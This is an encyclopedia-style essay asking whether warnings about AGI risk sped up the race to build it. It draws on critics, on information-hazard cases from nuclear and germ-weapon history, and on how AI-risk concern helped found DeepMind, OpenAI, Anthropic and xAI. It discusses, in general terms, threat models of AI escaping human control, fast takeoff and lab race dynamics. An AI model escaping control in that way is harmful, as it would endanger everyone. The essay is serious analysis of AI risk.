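# Responses to AI risk warnings that increased risk instead of reducing it

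## The claim that warnings about AI made AI more dangerous

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people do. Since the early 2000s, a loose circle of writers, researchers and donors has warned that such a system could escape human control and kill everyone, mainly because nobody yet knows how to give an AI goals that reliably match human ones (the alignment problem). Most of these warnings came from two overlapping movements, Rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalism grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's community website LessWrong, while effective altruism looks for how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Opponents call the people who issue the warnings "doomers", and the press now also uses the word.

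People who warn about AI want responses such as slower development, more money for alignment research, and laws. Some critics, including a few from inside the same circle, argue that much of the response left the world in more danger than if nobody had warned. "Response" here means anything that people, firms or states do because of a warning, whether or not the warner asked for it. The dispute is over whether the response lowers the risk of catastrophe compared with no response (helpful) or raises it (harmful).

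### Torres and Marcus

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, made the bluntest version of this claim in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* in June 2024, writing that no group had done more to speed up the race to AGI than the people warning about it. Torres's argument rests largely on what those people did. Shane Legg of DeepMind, Sam Altman and Elon Musk of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all said publicly that AGI might destroy humanity, and all co-founded companies to build advanced AI. Other worried people provided early funding, or ran the websites and conferences where future founders met.

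Torres also calls it plausible that without the doomers there would probably be no AGI race today. This is a much bigger claim than that doomers did the most to speed up the race, since the group that did the most might still have brought it forward by only six months. A list of founders and donors cannot establish what would have happened without the warnings. Torres also counts the founders as doomers because they voiced fear. That definition makes it almost automatically true that doomers built the laboratories, but it does not show that warning people about AGI makes them build it.

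Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), made a different case in March 2026, prompted by a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Amodei had refused to let the military use his company's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, signed a contract with Altman instead. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus wrote that Hegseth had pushed so hard "perhaps in part because of the hype." He argued that people who announced that AGI was imminent had given the AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that LLMs were critical to the nation's survival.

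Marcus was building on Casey Mock's essay *Pete Hegseth Got His Happy Meal*, which the blog post *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) quotes at length. Mock compares Hegseth to a six-year-old who has watched only McDonald's commercials and whose parents then drive him past a McDonald's. On this view, years of talk about AI as the turning point in history made officials want it.

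Torres and Marcus both blame the doomers, but they disagree about what the doomers got wrong. Torres thinks the race is real and that the doomers did harm by starting it. Marcus thinks the warnings oversold the technology, and the harms that concern him are mostly different: armies relying on unreliable software, companies with more power than their products justify, neglect of present abuses such as cybercrime and deepfake pornography, and a public that has stopped listening by the time real AGI arrives. His list of things LLMs could not do (tell the time, count letters, follow the rules of chess) dates from the summer of 2025, and the systems have improved a good deal since.

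The publicity argument holds even if he is wrong on that point, because an accurate warning that a technology will confer enormous power advertises it at least as well as an exaggerated one. The damage, however, depends on whether LLMs are a dead end. If they are, the extra billions bought a lot of unreliable software, but otherwise the money sped up progress toward what the warners feared.

### Sleepwalk bias

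A well-known argument suggests the opposite, that warnings tend to make disasters less likely. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Stefan Schubert (2016) observed that forecasters often underestimate how much people will do to avoid a bad outcome, an error he called sleepwalk bias. Marx, for example, did not expect the ruling classes to prevent revolution. Predictions of resource exhaustion and of computer failure at the turn of the millennium also proved wrong, because people saw the trouble coming and worked to avoid it.

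Schubert gives two reasons why people overlook reactions to a predicted danger. One is that extrapolating a trend takes less effort than working out how people will act to break it. The other is that people confuse warnings with predictions. A warning states what will happen unless people act, while a prediction states what will happen once everyone's reactions are counted. "If nobody fixes the date code, the banks' computers will fail in January 2000" is a warning, and it can be correct even though the computers ran fine. Read as a prediction that the computers would fail, it was wrong. Schubert thinks speakers blur the two, sometimes because an unconditional prediction of disaster moves people more than a conditional one does. Such a prediction can defeat itself by prompting people to prevent the disaster.

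Schubert accepted that people sometimes sleepwalk into catastrophe. He wrote that this is more likely when the catastrophe comes too fast, when it is hard to observe, when voters have more pressing concerns, when conflict or free-riding gets in the way, or when the problem is technically harder than it looked. Readers offered the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis as counterexamples. He replied that he agreed sleepwalking happens, and was asking only whether people expect more of it than actually occurs. That reply is fair, but nobody in the exchange had a representative sample of past warnings, so it is hard to say whether people more often overestimate or underestimate sleepwalking.

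People usually apply this idea to AI by arguing that doom forecasts are too gloomy because they leave out society's reaction. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett (2023) called the mistake "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" and cited events from that year as counterevidence, including President Biden's executive order on AI, a British safety summit, a congressional hearing and a public statement on extinction risk from leading scientists. He estimated a 60 to 90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035.

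Schubert expects "lots of work to reduce the risk of disaster, which will reduce the risk". This assumes that the work will succeed, but work aimed at reducing a risk can fail or can increase it. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* makes the same assumption when it says that predicting a disaster "probably reduces" the chance of one. Neither author argues for this assumption.

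Barnett comes closer to addressing responses that backfire. He allows that AI rules might be so poorly designed that they barely affect the risk of extinction, and he cites the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an American law whose ban on breaking copy protection may have discouraged cryptography research and left computer systems less secure. For AI itself, however, the bad cases he considers are wasted effort, or a small reduction in risk that requires large sacrifices elsewhere. He does not discuss the possibility that an energetic response makes catastrophe more likely.

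The First World War is a better example of a harmful response to danger than of sleepwalking. Governments had more than a month in the summer of 1914 to see what was coming, and they spent it sending ultimatums and mobilizing armies, largely because they feared what the others would do. A forecaster who underestimates a helpful response will be too pessimistic, as Schubert says, but one who underestimates a harmful response will be too optimistic. Sleepwalk bias is a reason to expect people to do something about AI, but not a reason to expect that their actions will help.

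### Three links that can each fail

A critic who claims that a warning backfired has to show that the warning caused the response, that the response would not have happened anyway, and that the response increased risk on balance.

There is some direct testimony that Yudkowsky's work led people to build AGI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", although Torres concedes that Altman was partly trolling. But it is unclear which part of Yudkowsky's work had this effect. The SL4 mailing list, which he set up in 2001 and to which Legg contributed, listed "strategies to accelerate the Singularity" as one of its topics (the Singularity being the point at which AI begins to redesign itself). The Singularity Summits, which he co-founded in 2006, covered the promise of AGI as well as the peril. Someone who came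 away wanting to build AGI may have been responding to the promise, in which case the warnings were incidental. The reactions of governments in 2023 raise a different doubt about causation. Barnett thought their timing strongly suggested that impressive new language models had prompted them, more than any special push by effective altruists.

In April 2017, Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that a second credible laboratory made an arms race with DeepMind more likely. Some of his readers in the AI-risk community disputed how much difference OpenAI had made. One pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook's AI group and probably the teams at Microsoft and Baidu were also serious players, and that all of them predated OpenAI. Another, Andrew Schreiber, said that OpenAI's role was tiny compared with that of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol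 by four games to one and then won sixty straight games against professionals. Those wins were highly visible in countries where Go matters far more than chess does in the West.

The AlphaGo objection is weaker if Torres is right that DeepMind found its first money through Yudkowsky's summit, because AlphaGo can then also be traced to the people warning about AI. The objection about Google, Microsoft and Baidu is stronger, since nobody has traced those groups to warnings about extinction. Whether AI would have advanced "anyway" is also a matter of degree. Torres says that without the summit DeepMind might not have got off the ground, "or at least not when it did", but never starting is very different from starting later. A useful answer would include an estimate of how many years sooner AI advanced because of the warnings, and who would have led the field without them.

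### When faster progress means more risk

Even if the warnings caused a response that sped up AI progress, and nothing like it would have happened without them, they did not necessarily make AI more dangerous. Critics tend to treat it as obvious that faster progress means more danger, but the risk depends on how far safety research, and the laws and institutions around it, have come by the time dangerous systems arrive.

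Suppose, for illustration, that adequate alignment methods are ten years away and dangerous systems are fifteen years away. If acceleration brings the systems forward to year twelve, little changes except the date, because the methods are still ready first. If it brings them forward to year eight, they arrive before anyone can control them, unless the same rush of money and talent has also sped up the alignment methods. Acceleration is therefore harmful only if capabilities gain on safety by enough that dangerous systems arrive first.

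Hoffman gives three reasons to think that faster AI development would be more dangerous. He expects alignment to be harder than capability, so a team in a hurry would get its AI working before making it safe. He also worries about a fast takeoff, in which an AI past some threshold improves itself more quickly than people can follow, leaving only one chance to get it right. Finally, a team that fears its competitor will release something dangerous may skip its own checks to get there first, and a competitor that sees this has a reason to do the same. He allows that there may be plenty of time to correct mistakes if progress stays gradual even beyond human level. Barnett expects gradual progress, with years to study the failures of individual models before the stakes become extreme. Much of the disagreement over whether the warnings backfired therefore comes from an older disagreement about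 how fast takeoff will be.

Some effects of the warnings reduce the risk. One of Hoffman's readers remarked that people take safety proposals more seriously when they come from an organization that also does first-rate AI research, and a small institute with only arguments had often struggled to be heard. It may also be better for people worried about the risk to lead AI development than for firms that never considered it. How much this helps depends on whether those people stay worried under commercial pressure.

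Warnings can also raise risk without speeding up AI development. In 2017, Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI and DeepMind were not working on anything very relevant to superintelligence. In that case, he objected that OpenAI would divert money, attention and talented recruits that might have gone to long-term alignment research. A warning also raises risk if it moves control of a system from a cautious owner to a reckless one.

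### Wanted, opposed and half-heard

What the warner could have done differently depends on how the harmful response relates to what the warner was asking for.

Sometimes people who warn about AI also choose to support its development. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led an early funding round for Anthropic in 2021. Two years later he was among the first to sign the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. People disagree sharply about whether Anthropic has raised or lowered the risk. If it has raised it, then a leading warner helped fund the increase, and the mistake was in the plan to fund the company, which a better public response to warnings would not have prevented.

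In other cases, people understand and believe the warning, then respond in a way the warner thinks is a terrible idea. OpenAI's founders accepted that AGI was dangerous and set up a laboratory to build it. In Torres's reconstruction, worried builders commonly reason that someone is going to make AGI eventually, so it might as well be them. When Hoffman asked around the AI-risk community, he found nobody willing to defend OpenAI "as conceived" as their own opinion. Such cases are not always clear-cut. By then a large funder sympathetic to effective altruism had bought a seat on OpenAI's board, hoping to be a good influence, so some warners were funding a project that others deplored. A clearer explanation of the danger would not have helped here either, since the founders already understood it.

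Some people accept only part of the warning. According to Mock, Hegseth absorbed the idea that whoever controls AI controls the future, but disregarded the warning that AI is uncontrollable. Some of the talk in Washington and Beijing about a national race may have a similar origin. In the passages that *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* quotes, Mock argues that the warners went wrong by assuming officials would weigh arguments sensibly, without accounting for impulsiveness, bad faith and petty rivalry.

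This account of Hegseth's motives is conjecture. Marcus qualifies it with "perhaps", and officials could have picked up the same idea from the companies' sales pitches. But of the three cases, this is the one in which the wording of a warning and the choice of audience could have made the most difference, because someone can be attracted by the claim that AI "will be immensely powerful" and ignore the rest of the warning.

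## How describing a danger can advertise its power: nuclear and biological weapons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this effect in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or help someone cause it. A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is hazardous because of its detail. The bare idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction can also be hazardous, because a well-prepared developer may be able to work out the details alone. An attention hazard is the harm people do by drawing attention to something dangerous, even if it is already public.

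A warning can help attackers because effective methods of attack are hard to identify. Someone who wants to do great damage has countless methods to try, and most would fail. Defenders also look for the few that would succeed, and when they publish a warning they share what they found. If public discussion concentrates on defending against viruses, an adversary can conclude that viruses are a better prospect than explosives or chemicals. The better defenders have identified their worst weaknesses, the more their conclusions help the attacker.

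Anyone who warns about a weapon also tells listeners that it is possible and powerful. Most listeners want protection from it, but a few want its power for themselves. Keeping quiet can also be risky, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable.

Bostrom catalogued these harms but did not estimate how common they are. He wrote that "one likes to believe" that research into such risks reduces them on balance. The history of nuclear and biological weapons is some evidence that the mechanism is real, but each case needs the same three checks as the claims about AI.

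### The Einstein–Szilard letter

In the summer of 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard helped draft a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs, hinted that Germany was already interested, and urged the president to speed up American research and secure a supply of ore. Roosevelt received it in October and set up an advisory committee on uranium. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* dates the American bomb project from that committee. Szilard wanted the president to take an interest in the bomb, so the letter was not an attention hazard in the usual sense.

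The letter probably mattered less than its fame suggests. The historian Lawrence Badash (1986) describes how quickly people recognized fission as a likely way to harness atomic energy. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet bomb, points out in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that four countries made decisions about a bomb during the war. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. Britain's MAUD committee confirmed in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible within a few years. That October, Roosevelt's science adviser, Vannevar Bush, briefed him on the committee's report, and Roosevelt told Bush to go ahead.

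Without Szilard's letter, the United States might have started later, but the British work would still have reached it. Frisch and Peierls were refugees too, so the fear of Hitler that moved Szilard could have started a project through their work instead. The argument that this fear produced the bomb is much stronger than the argument that one letter did.

The fear was reasonable in 1939, because the German army already had physicists working on fission when Roosevelt read the letter. But Germany decided against a full bomb programme. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named a sum so small that Speer concluded the physicists were not serious. According to War on the Rocks, American intelligence eventually judged, correctly, that the Germans were well behind.

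The American project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The first test followed in July, and in August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Szilard had helped to start the project but had no power to redirect it. Before the test, he had given a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. The editors who later published it thought it had forecast the post-war trouble with the Soviet Union.

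Whether the American bomb raised the risk depends heavily on how it changed Soviet plans. In May 1945 the Soviet project was still mostly laboratory work, and its leaders were asking for about 400 more people. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made it a crash programme. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, including uranium miners in Eastern Europe. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have proceeded without intelligence from the West, but more slowly. Bostrom suggests that a country with overwhelming conventional superiority might end up worse off if it rushed to invent a fission bomb long before its enemies could have built one, because the technology leaks and makes wars more destructive.

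With hindsight, the American programme fits that description fairly well. Szilard's letter looks like a blunder mainly to people who know how the German project ended. In 1939 nobody could be sure that Germany would fail, and a German monopoly might have been far worse than an arms race with Stalin.

Fear of a rival's bomb may have influenced Germany too. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, Heisenberg later attributed the Nazi government's change of mind about nuclear physics to concern about an American bomb. This is weak evidence, because he had reasons to present German work as a reaction to someone else's, but it is what we would expect if each side's fear increased the other's.

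### Zawahiri's message

Al-Qaeda provides a rarer kind of evidence, an adversary's statement that a warning gave him the idea. It appears in a message dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Muhammad Atif, who ran al-Qaeda's military committee. The message was among the files on two computers that a *Wall Street Journal* reporter bought in Kabul after the American invasion of Afghanistan. The seller said the computers came from Atif's office. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*.

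Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying aloud that anyone could make them from common materials. He had been reading a book on the subject and listed the weapons' attractions: they were as destructive as nuclear weapons, they claimed more victims because detection took days, and they were very difficult to defend against. Someone seeking money for biodefence would make the same points. The month after he wrote this, he and Atif started a programme.

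Pita and Gunaratna think the enemy in question may have been William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

It is harder to show that al-Qaeda would otherwise have ignored such weapons. The group had a committee for weapons of mass destruction from the early 1990s, and bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. Harmouch (2026) traces the work to a "longstanding ambition". Former CIA director George Tenet thought the interest began when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* draws on a manuscript by a purported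 member of al-Qaeda's ruling council, according to which the leaders first wanted such weapons as a deterrent and tried to get nuclear ones.

The warnings probably directed the ambition toward germs rather than creating it. If so, they shortened the search in the way Bostrom describes.

The programme, which had a budget of between $2,000 and $4,000, failed. Its first microbiologist could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and al-Qaeda abandoned the Kandahar laboratory when the American-led invasion began in October 2001. Zawahiri had believed the warnings' mistaken claim that these weapons are easy to make. Even military programmes have struggled to produce anthrax spores on a large scale, and Aum Shinrikyo, though well funded, acquired only a harmless vaccine strain. An exaggerated warning may therefore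 lead amateurs to waste their time, but a more capable group could follow the same hint and succeed.

### Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

In 1925, governments met in Geneva to discuss the arms trade and agreed to ban the use of poison gas in war. According to NTI, Poland proposed adding bacteriological weapons to the ban, and the other delegations accepted. Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor, reportedly saw the ban as a sign that such weapons were useful. According to Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program*, he reasoned that if the whole world was willing to outlaw such a weapon, it could benefit a country that wanted to expand.

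There is little evidence that Ishii thought this. The historian Keiichi Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, writes only that "it is said" that the signing of the Protocol first convinced him. Ishii also had other arguments, such as that bacteria were cheaper than conventional arms, and he spent two years studying research facilities in America and Europe. In 1932 he founded a laboratory in Tokyo with the approval of senior army officers. That same year Japan set up a puppet state in Manchuria, which gave him somewhere to experiment on people out of sight. The army's interest in the weapon and its freedom to act in Manchuria seem to have mattered more than the treaty, which at most gave Ishii a good argument to use with his superiors.

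Tsuneishi's records show that the programme's experiments had killed 850 people by July 1943, and specialists widely accept a figure of 3,000 deaths at the main site by the end of the war. In October 1940, Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on the city of Ningbo, starting an epidemic that killed 106 people. But in the Zhejiang campaign of 1942, Ishii's germs made more than 10,000 Japanese soldiers ill and killed over 1,700 of them, after which the general staff lost confidence in germ warfare.

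The Protocol did not necessarily make the world more dangerous, even if it did inspire Ishii. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, notes that the treaty did not stop states from acquiring or stockpiling the weapons, but argues that by making their use illegitimate it laid the foundations for complete bans decades later. The treaty's overall effect is hard to judge because one would have to compare whatever it added to Ishii's programme with every programme it discouraged, and states seldom keep records of weapons they decided not to build.

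### Flerov and the missing papers

Szilard had tried secrecy as well as warning. He urged physicists to keep fission results to themselves, and American journals eventually stopped publishing them. The editors of *Physical Review* withheld research relevant to the Manhattan Project for fear that German scientists would use it, and published it only in 1946 (APS News, 2024).

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover spontaneous fission in 1940, went through the foreign journals in 1942 to catch up on the subject. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, America or Germany had published anything on fission for two years. He concluded that they must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say that the Soviet Union needed its own programme. In a passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, Igor Golovin, another veteran of the Soviet project, recalled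 much later that the "complete lack of any American response" to the 1940 discovery had helped convince Soviet scientists that the Americans were working on a bomb.

Flerov's inference was correct about the Americans, but his letter may have changed little. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. The physicist Maslov had urged military use of atomic energy a year earlier, in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941). Soviet spies had also sent the MAUD report to Moscow in October 1941, where the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a study of the uranium bomb in September 1942, after separate information about German work arrived. He had spies in London and later at Los Alamos, so he did not need Flerov's count of journal articles.

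Publishing would have been risky too. Before the silence began, Peierls had published a paper on how to calculate critical mass, the amount of material needed for an explosive chain reaction. He later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. In 1941, two Soviet physicists used the paper to calculate that about 10 kilograms would be enough. Heisenberg's group never worked this out clearly, and in captivity in 1945 he was still confused about how much material a bomb required. Although the gap in the journals revealed that the Americans were interested, it kept the results in the missing papers secret. If the main worry was a German bomb, the editors may well have made the right choice. Keeping quiet works best before outsiders have started paying attention, because suddenly ending a lively public discussion attracts attention.

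### How far the weapons cases apply to AI

These cases show that a warning can advertise a weapon's power, but not how often this happens. Writers remember them because something went wrong, and there would be an example like Zawahiri's whether one warning in three backfired or one in three thousand. The surviving evidence is also incomplete in both directions. Most people who get a dangerous idea from a warning don't leave a record that a reporter later finds, and people whom a warning frightens away from a weapon leave even less trace. To estimate the frequency properly, researchers would have to list warnings without regard to how they turned out, and then follow each one.

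AI also differs from a secret weapon because businesses develop it commercially and largely in the open, and they expect large civilian gains. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It reported the common objections that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy and that private companies do much of the research. A company that can sell a chatbot to millions of customers has a reason to build AI even if nobody warns that it is dangerous.

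This makes an attention hazard a less plausible explanation for the present boom than for the early 2000s, when AI did little of practical value and few people took AGI seriously. Someone who brought up AGI then, even to warn about it, drew attention to an idea that most researchers ignored. Today a warning adds less to what an investor can see in a product demonstration. But a government that thought of AI as just a useful industry may still get a new idea from a warning that AI could decide who rules the world.

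AGI's civilian benefits also change who responds to a warning. Zawahiri and Ishii wanted to kill people, but someone drawn to AGI by a warning may want to cure diseases or keep AGI out of worse hands, and can do harm without intending any. Such people are harder to deter than terrorists, and few would want to keep information from them. Their projects may also be harder to stop. Altman was already talking about a "Manhattan Project" for AI in 2015, and others have since called for a government one. The original continued after Germany was defeated, even though a weapon was all it could produce. An AI project that lost its first justification would still have customers, which would be another reason to continue.

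## How worry about AI helped to found and fund the leading laboratories

People who feared AI helped to found or fund four of the leading laboratories: DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and xAI in 2023. The evidence about motives is best for OpenAI, because Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman and the company made many of the founders' private emails public.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind with the explicit aim of creating AGI. In a 2011 Q&A for LessWrong, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate.

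The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before trying to build AGI. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, and it is hard to make something safe without knowing what it is. If he was right, building AGI is partly how people learn to make it safe, so someone can be very worried and still go ahead. Legg also thought too few people were aware of the risk. But he called awareness a double-edged sword, because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

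Legg gave these answers a year after DeepMind began, so they are poor evidence that fear made him start it. DeepMind's early funding has a clearer connection to the people issuing warnings. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010. According to Salon, Hassabis then followed Peter Thiel, the billionaire who had co-founded the summit with Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil, to his mansion and asked him to invest. Salon puts Thiel's investment at $1.85 million, while other accounts put it above $2 million. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce Hassabis to Thiel.

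Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear. In *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Thiel was comfortable with the company partly because backing AGI was so contrarian. By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing more, because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Yudkowsky's summit mattered because it introduced the founders to one of the few rich people then willing to fund AGI. A conference that covered only AI's benefits might also have introduced them.

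Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind because he was afraid of AI. Salon dates the investment to 2011. In August of that year, he told a physics conference in Copenhagen that AIs superior to humans would wipe people out, according to Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). His biography for *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* lists him as a former investor director of DeepMind. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" and steer the technology toward safety. By then he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, and he thought the strategy had failed. He complained that company leaders who worried about AI in private avoided doing anything about it in public.

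Musk was also an early investor in DeepMind. According to Mallaby, he boasted about his stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and this may have helped prompt Google to buy the company in 2014. If so, Musk contributed to DeepMind's sale to Google, the owner he soon came to fear most.

### OpenAI

On the evening of 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk. He had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project" for AI, with a nonprofit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

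A month later Altman proposed that the new laboratory should create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He and Musk had also discussed a public letter about regulating AI, which Altman now suggested holding back until the laboratory was under way. Musk agreed to the whole plan.

In later emails, OpenAI's founders worried about DeepMind. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He urged his colleagues to work urgently and achieve something significant within six to nine months. In 2017 his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever resisted his demand for control of the company. They said they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to 

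create a company in which Musk could become the dictator. Musk left the board in 2018. That December he wrote that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant and that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands, according to Tech Emails, an archive of court exhibits.

Musk gave the jury a simpler story in April 2026, testifying that OpenAI exists because Page once called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life-forms. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk placed this conversation in 2015, but Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates it to 2013. If Isaacson is right, the insult came about two years before OpenAI was founded, and in between Musk tried to buy DeepMind and lost it to Google. That loss explains his hostility to Hassabis at least as well as the insult does. Musk also had a reason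 to stress OpenAI's public-spirited origins, since he was accusing Altman of betraying them. The verdict left the matter open because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

Other observers doubt that fear was a major motive. In Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI, asks whether anyone still believes that love of humanity drives these companies. He thinks the motive is power. The documents offer much support for his view, but fear and ambition are hard to separate. Someone who thinks whoever controls AGI will rule the world has both a selfish and an unselfish reason to want control, and each reason makes the other easier to believe.

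Altman traced some of his interest in AGI to the warnings. On 3 February 2023 he tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He also credited Yudkowsky with a part in OpenAI's founding and with helping DeepMind find funding when AGI was far outside respectable discussion. The tweet was partly trolling, and "more than anyone else" is hard to believe of someone who built none of the technology. But the narrower claims about DeepMind's funding and Altman's own interest fit the rest of the evidence.

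### Anthropic and xAI

Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. According to Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI, he wanted a model good enough for people to discuss human values with it and correct its answers (an early use of reinforcement learning from human feedback). He also argued that OpenAI should scale up its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have a lead over less careful developers and could use the lead to work on safety.

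For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some colleagues argued for growing more gradually, but Altman backed him. The plan relied on other people to hold back a product once it existed. Altman sold access to GPT-3 within months, and Amodei apparently felt misled.

In 2021 Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They later described the split as a disagreement about safety. Hao accepts this but thinks it was also about power, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed, and several of the group thought Altman had manipulated them. The founders were also in a hurry. Some of them had found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and its size and the data and computing power used to train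 it. These laws implied that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising, so anyone who wanted to compete had to start soon.

Anthropic's first funding came largely from people who shared its founders' fears about AI. Tallinn led the $124 million round and put in $25 million of it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a large donor to effective altruist causes, also invested. Tallinn has said in an interview that he avoids accelerating AI companies by always being a small investor, which is hard to reconcile with leading this round and supplying a fifth of the money.

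He has also replied to critics that AI would have advanced nearly as fast without his money. He concedes, though, that they have a point if he should choose as though deciding for everyone who reasons as he does. One worried investor may change little, but many investors who all bought stakes to have a voice could fund an entire company. Others reply that even his own effect was larger than he thinks. Early investors are harder to replace than late ones, and many of Anthropic's first employees joined because people they trusted on safety had endorsed it.

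In early 2023 Musk signed the same pause letter as Tallinn, and four months later he announced xAI. By then he had fallen out with OpenAI, which he thought had abandoned its purpose. He had helped to start OpenAI partly because he feared that a big corporation would control AI, yet he has since merged xAI into SpaceX. Worry explains this founding less than it explains the other three. Musk had warned about AI for a decade, but in 2023 he also had a grievance against OpenAI, the money to start a competitor and a booming market to enter.

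### An argument available to every founder

The people behind these companies used much the same argument for building AGI themselves. They argued that someone would build it whatever they did, and that they would be more careful than whoever did so in their place. They also argued that a laboratory at the frontier can influence how everyone else builds AGI, through its research, its example and its standing with governments, while people with no laboratory are easy to ignore.

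Each founder could reasonably believe that their own laboratory would be more careful, but so could anyone else who distrusted the current leader. Altman and Musk distrusted Google and founded OpenAI. Amodei and Musk later distrusted Altman and founded Anthropic and xAI, respectively. The older laboratories stayed open, so each new one added a competitor.

The claim that someone will build AGI anyway also doesn't specify when. It is true whether AGI would otherwise come in 2030 or 2060, yet the difference could determine whether anyone has learned to control it by then. People who act on the claim bring the date closer, which makes AGI look more inevitable to the next founder. The founders' belief that they will be more careful is their own judgment, made before they have investors to satisfy or a product to defend.

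Hassabis had wanted to avoid a race by gathering the best researchers into one team. According to Mallaby, DeepMind invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a safety board meeting at SpaceX in 2015. Both heard DeepMind's plans and then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis felt double-crossed. A single laboratory would have put AGI in the hands of one corporation, and its caution would have depended on Google's patience, but its researchers would have had less reason to hurry.

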